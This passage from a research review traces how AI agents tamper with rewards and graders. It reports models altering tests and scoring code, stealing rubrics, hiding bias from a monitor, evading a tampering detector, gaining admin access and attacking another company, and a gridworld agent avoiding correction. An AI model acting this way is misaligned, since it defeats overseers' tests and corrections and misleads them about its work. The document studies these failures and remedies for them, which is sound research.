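But the methods that saved on human labels did so by leaving out the exploits that are hardest to recognize. If labelers consistently prefer flattery, two reward models trained on their choices will probably both overrate it. The Auditor may miss it too, because flattering answers differ from rejected ones in the same direction as the answers people preferred. To find such errors, someone has to judge the answers more carefully than the original labelers did. Three minutes per question was not enough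 for the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, so each reliable label could take much longer. The agenda's concern about cost is therefore unresolved for these exploits.

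## Did agents tamper with the reward process itself?

Leike and colleagues hedged most in their forecast about agents tampering with the feedback, observations, code or stored reward. They found known examples, such as the Super Mario World bug, rather contrived, and thought that how much tampering mattered might depend on good software design. For instance, developers could avoid buffer overflows, bugs that let a program write data outside the memory reserved for it.

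### Planning with today's reward model

The agenda's main remedy was for planning agents to score future outcomes with their current reward model. An ordinary planning agent tries to maximize the sum of

r_t(s_t)

over future times t, where s_t is the state of the world at time t and r_t is the reward function that will be running then. Under the remedy, an agent that chooses at time k maximizes the sum of r_k(s_t) instead, and no later action can change r_k.

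If today's reward model gives a dirty table 2 points, the two sums for the table-clearing robot that could edit its own code might compare as follows.

| Plan | Table afterward | Score from the model running afterward | Score from today's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the table | Clean | 9 | 9 |
| Edit the code so that everything scores 100 | Dirty | 100 | 2 |

The ordinary planner edits the code. The other planner clears the table.

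Everitt and colleagues showed that this is not enough when the user is also changing the reward function, as happens with online feedback. In their gridworld, an agent is supposed to deliver diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles changes the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary agent uses the tiles to make both valuable and then collects both.

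An agent that plans with its current reward function leaves the tiles alone. But if it also predicts that a correction would change its later behavior, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, because switching to diamonds would score lower under its current rewards. The version that worked plans as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The correction takes effect, and the agent gathers diamonds. As the agenda had claimed, neither version has an incentive to change its own reward function, but only the second is safe to combine with online feedback.

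The guarantee for the second version has two conditions. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs could read the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Second, the reward must depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is installed. For an agent that does take corrections into account, there is a third condition, that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might tamper to learn something from the user's reaction. Everitt and colleagues accept that these conditions may not fully hold in many settings.

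The remedy also doesn't protect the camera. If the robot hangs a photograph of a clean table in front of the lens, today's reward model gives the image 9 points, and hanging a photograph is less work than clearing a table. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss rewarding the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. A robot that has hung up a photograph can still predict that the table is dirty. But the reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent could game it by forming beliefs that the function interprets wrongly.

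### A reward the agent can pick up

Tampering was still largely theoretical in 2020, when the examples Krakovna and colleagues gave were hypothetical. Agents can't tamper with the reward in ordinary simulators, because nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that delivers it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed that protection. Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the 2018 agenda, were on the team.

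REALab is a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks. The software sets the distance, and the agent then reads whatever distance it finds. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading from then on. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode.

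An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning went straight to the blocks and carried them off, ignoring the apples. An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent, trained on advice about the value of each action, also collected apples, but picked up a block whenever it passed close to one.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to remove this last incentive to tamper. Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's judgment of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent maximizes only the approval of its next action, so it gains nothing by walking across the room to reach a block. But when a block is within reach, grabbing it inflates the feedback on that action.

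Decoupled approval breaks the link between the action an agent takes and the feedback it receives. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and receives feedback on the other.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to take an apple or grab a block. The supervisor's approval is 1 for taking the apple and 0 for grabbing the block, but grabbing the block adds 10 to the value the blocks show.

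| Feedback is given on | Average reading for the apple | Average reading for the grab |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 10 |
| A separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, the agent grabs the block half the time regardless of which action the feedback is about, so both readings rise by 5 and the apple stays ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues proved that this method works whenever tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action.

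An episode counted as tampering if the reading was ever more than 10 away from the true feedback. Even an agent with a protected reward channel sometimes crossed this threshold, although it had nothing to gain by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
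| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Protected reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came from approval and short-sighted training. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with the policy-gradient algorithm it lowered the rate to that of the protected agent.

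The detector failed in much the same way as a frozen reward model. It was a neural network trained to recognize tampering, and it caught every case when tested on an ordinary agent that was not in its training data. Uesato and colleagues then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The agent learned to shift both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

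These results come from two training runs per method, with a simulated supervisor whose approval was accurate by design. The proof also excludes what the researchers call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback given to those same actions, as when an assistant persuades its user to approve of persuasion. A human supervisor would also find it harder to judge actions that the agent never carries out.

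### Tampering that takes several steps

Short-sighted training is also the basis of MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind introduced in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. If disabling a camera now makes a large reward possible later, training reinforces the disabling. MONA trains each action only on

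immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

One test was a gridworld in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. The agent is supposed to push in only one of two boxes, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. An agent trained to plan far enough ahead used a box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent did not block the camera, because doing so earned nothing at that step and the overseer did not approve of it.

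In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training produced correct tests so simple that a bad program could pass them. The measured reward was high, but the programs scored poorly on better, hidden tests. Training with MONA on the same two rewards produced a lower measured reward but better programs.

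A third test shows that a monitor can miss this kind of coordination. A model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then approved or rejected them from its summaries alone. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100%. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, then used that tone to decide. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

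MONA can't prevent an exploit that takes a single step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected answers. It also requires approval that doesn't depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results that a frozen copy of the model achieved, the loan model signaled nationality again. MONA also limits performance, because an overseer would probably not have approved AlphaGo's move 37 in advance. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise more monitoring instead.

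### Coding agents and their graders

Kumar and colleagues predicted that tampering would be hard to avoid when an agent has to handle parts of the feedback mechanism to do its job. Coding agents are in this position because they edit files and run programs, and the tests that grade them are often files on the same computer. NIST, the US standards agency, also points out that running code gives agents many unintended ways to complete an evaluation.

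The independent evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had altered tests or scoring code and had found the answers the grader used to check their work. In one task, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the timing so that its program appeared to run almost instantly. In another, it made the grader award a perfect score.

The rate of cheating varied widely between tasks. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the second set overall, perhaps because the model could read the entire scoring function there. Those tasks may also have been harder.

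The Atari agents had no concept of what their designers wanted, but o3 often did. After o3 proposed a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made little difference. When a version of one task described the work as helping scientists with real research, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

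In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave coding agents programming problems in an environment that let them easily edit the test files or hard-code the expected answers. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly. A language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

More cases followed in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. METR could not reliably estimate the longest tasks the model could complete, measured by how long they take people. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

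*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to steal the grading rubric in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of tasks. It also describes OpenAI models that exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training and gained administrator control. In July they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. These models were looking for answers, which is different from altering a score, but the episode shows how hard it is to meet the agenda's condition about software design, since the models found another weakness within days after OpenAI patched the first ones.

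Most of these graders are programs that people wrote, not learned reward models. The cases are relevant to the forecast about tampering, but they are little evidence of whether agents exploit errors in a learned reward. Models also don't train on evaluation scores, so those scores aren't rewards. METR treats cheating in evaluations as evidence of habits that earned rewards in training. Rogero reprints more direct evidence from training, where OpenAI models planned in their reasoning to make a check pass regardless of what their program did.

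The evidence is less clear on whether tampering increases with capability, as Everitt and colleagues expected it would. Rogero finds that exploits have become more sophisticated, but the studies he reviews have conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more often. Two found that they generally do, though each found exceptions among one company's models, and a third found the opposite.

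METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as happened with the detector in REALab. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring code and then repairing them. The agenda recommended a similar approach to tampering, although developers have to find each weakness before they can repair it.

### Cases that fit neither category well

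Rewriting the tests counts as tampering, while writing a program that contains the expected answers counts as gaming them. The simple tests in the MONA experiment are harder to classify because the agent changed how its program would be graded, but it had been asked to write the tests, and they were correct. An agent that steals an answer key defeats the grader without changing it.

Everitt and colleagues explain that an agent's actions alone can't show whether it tampered with the reward function. The answer also depends on which part of the environment the designer regards as the reward function, and on what the designer assumed the agent would leave alone. They describe tampering with observations as "a specific variety of gaming", because the reward function is still intact but receives false input. Wang and colleagues instead group rewritten tests with camera-angle tricks as exploitation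 of the environment, and put manipulation of a judge in a separate category.

It is hardest to say what counts as tampering when the feedback comes from a person. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that nudges people toward destinations that are easier to reach. The users are satisfied and the system earns its reward, but it has changed the preferences it was supposed to serve. Protecting the software would not help, because the system has not interfered with it, and a more accurate model of the users' new preferences would reward the nudging.
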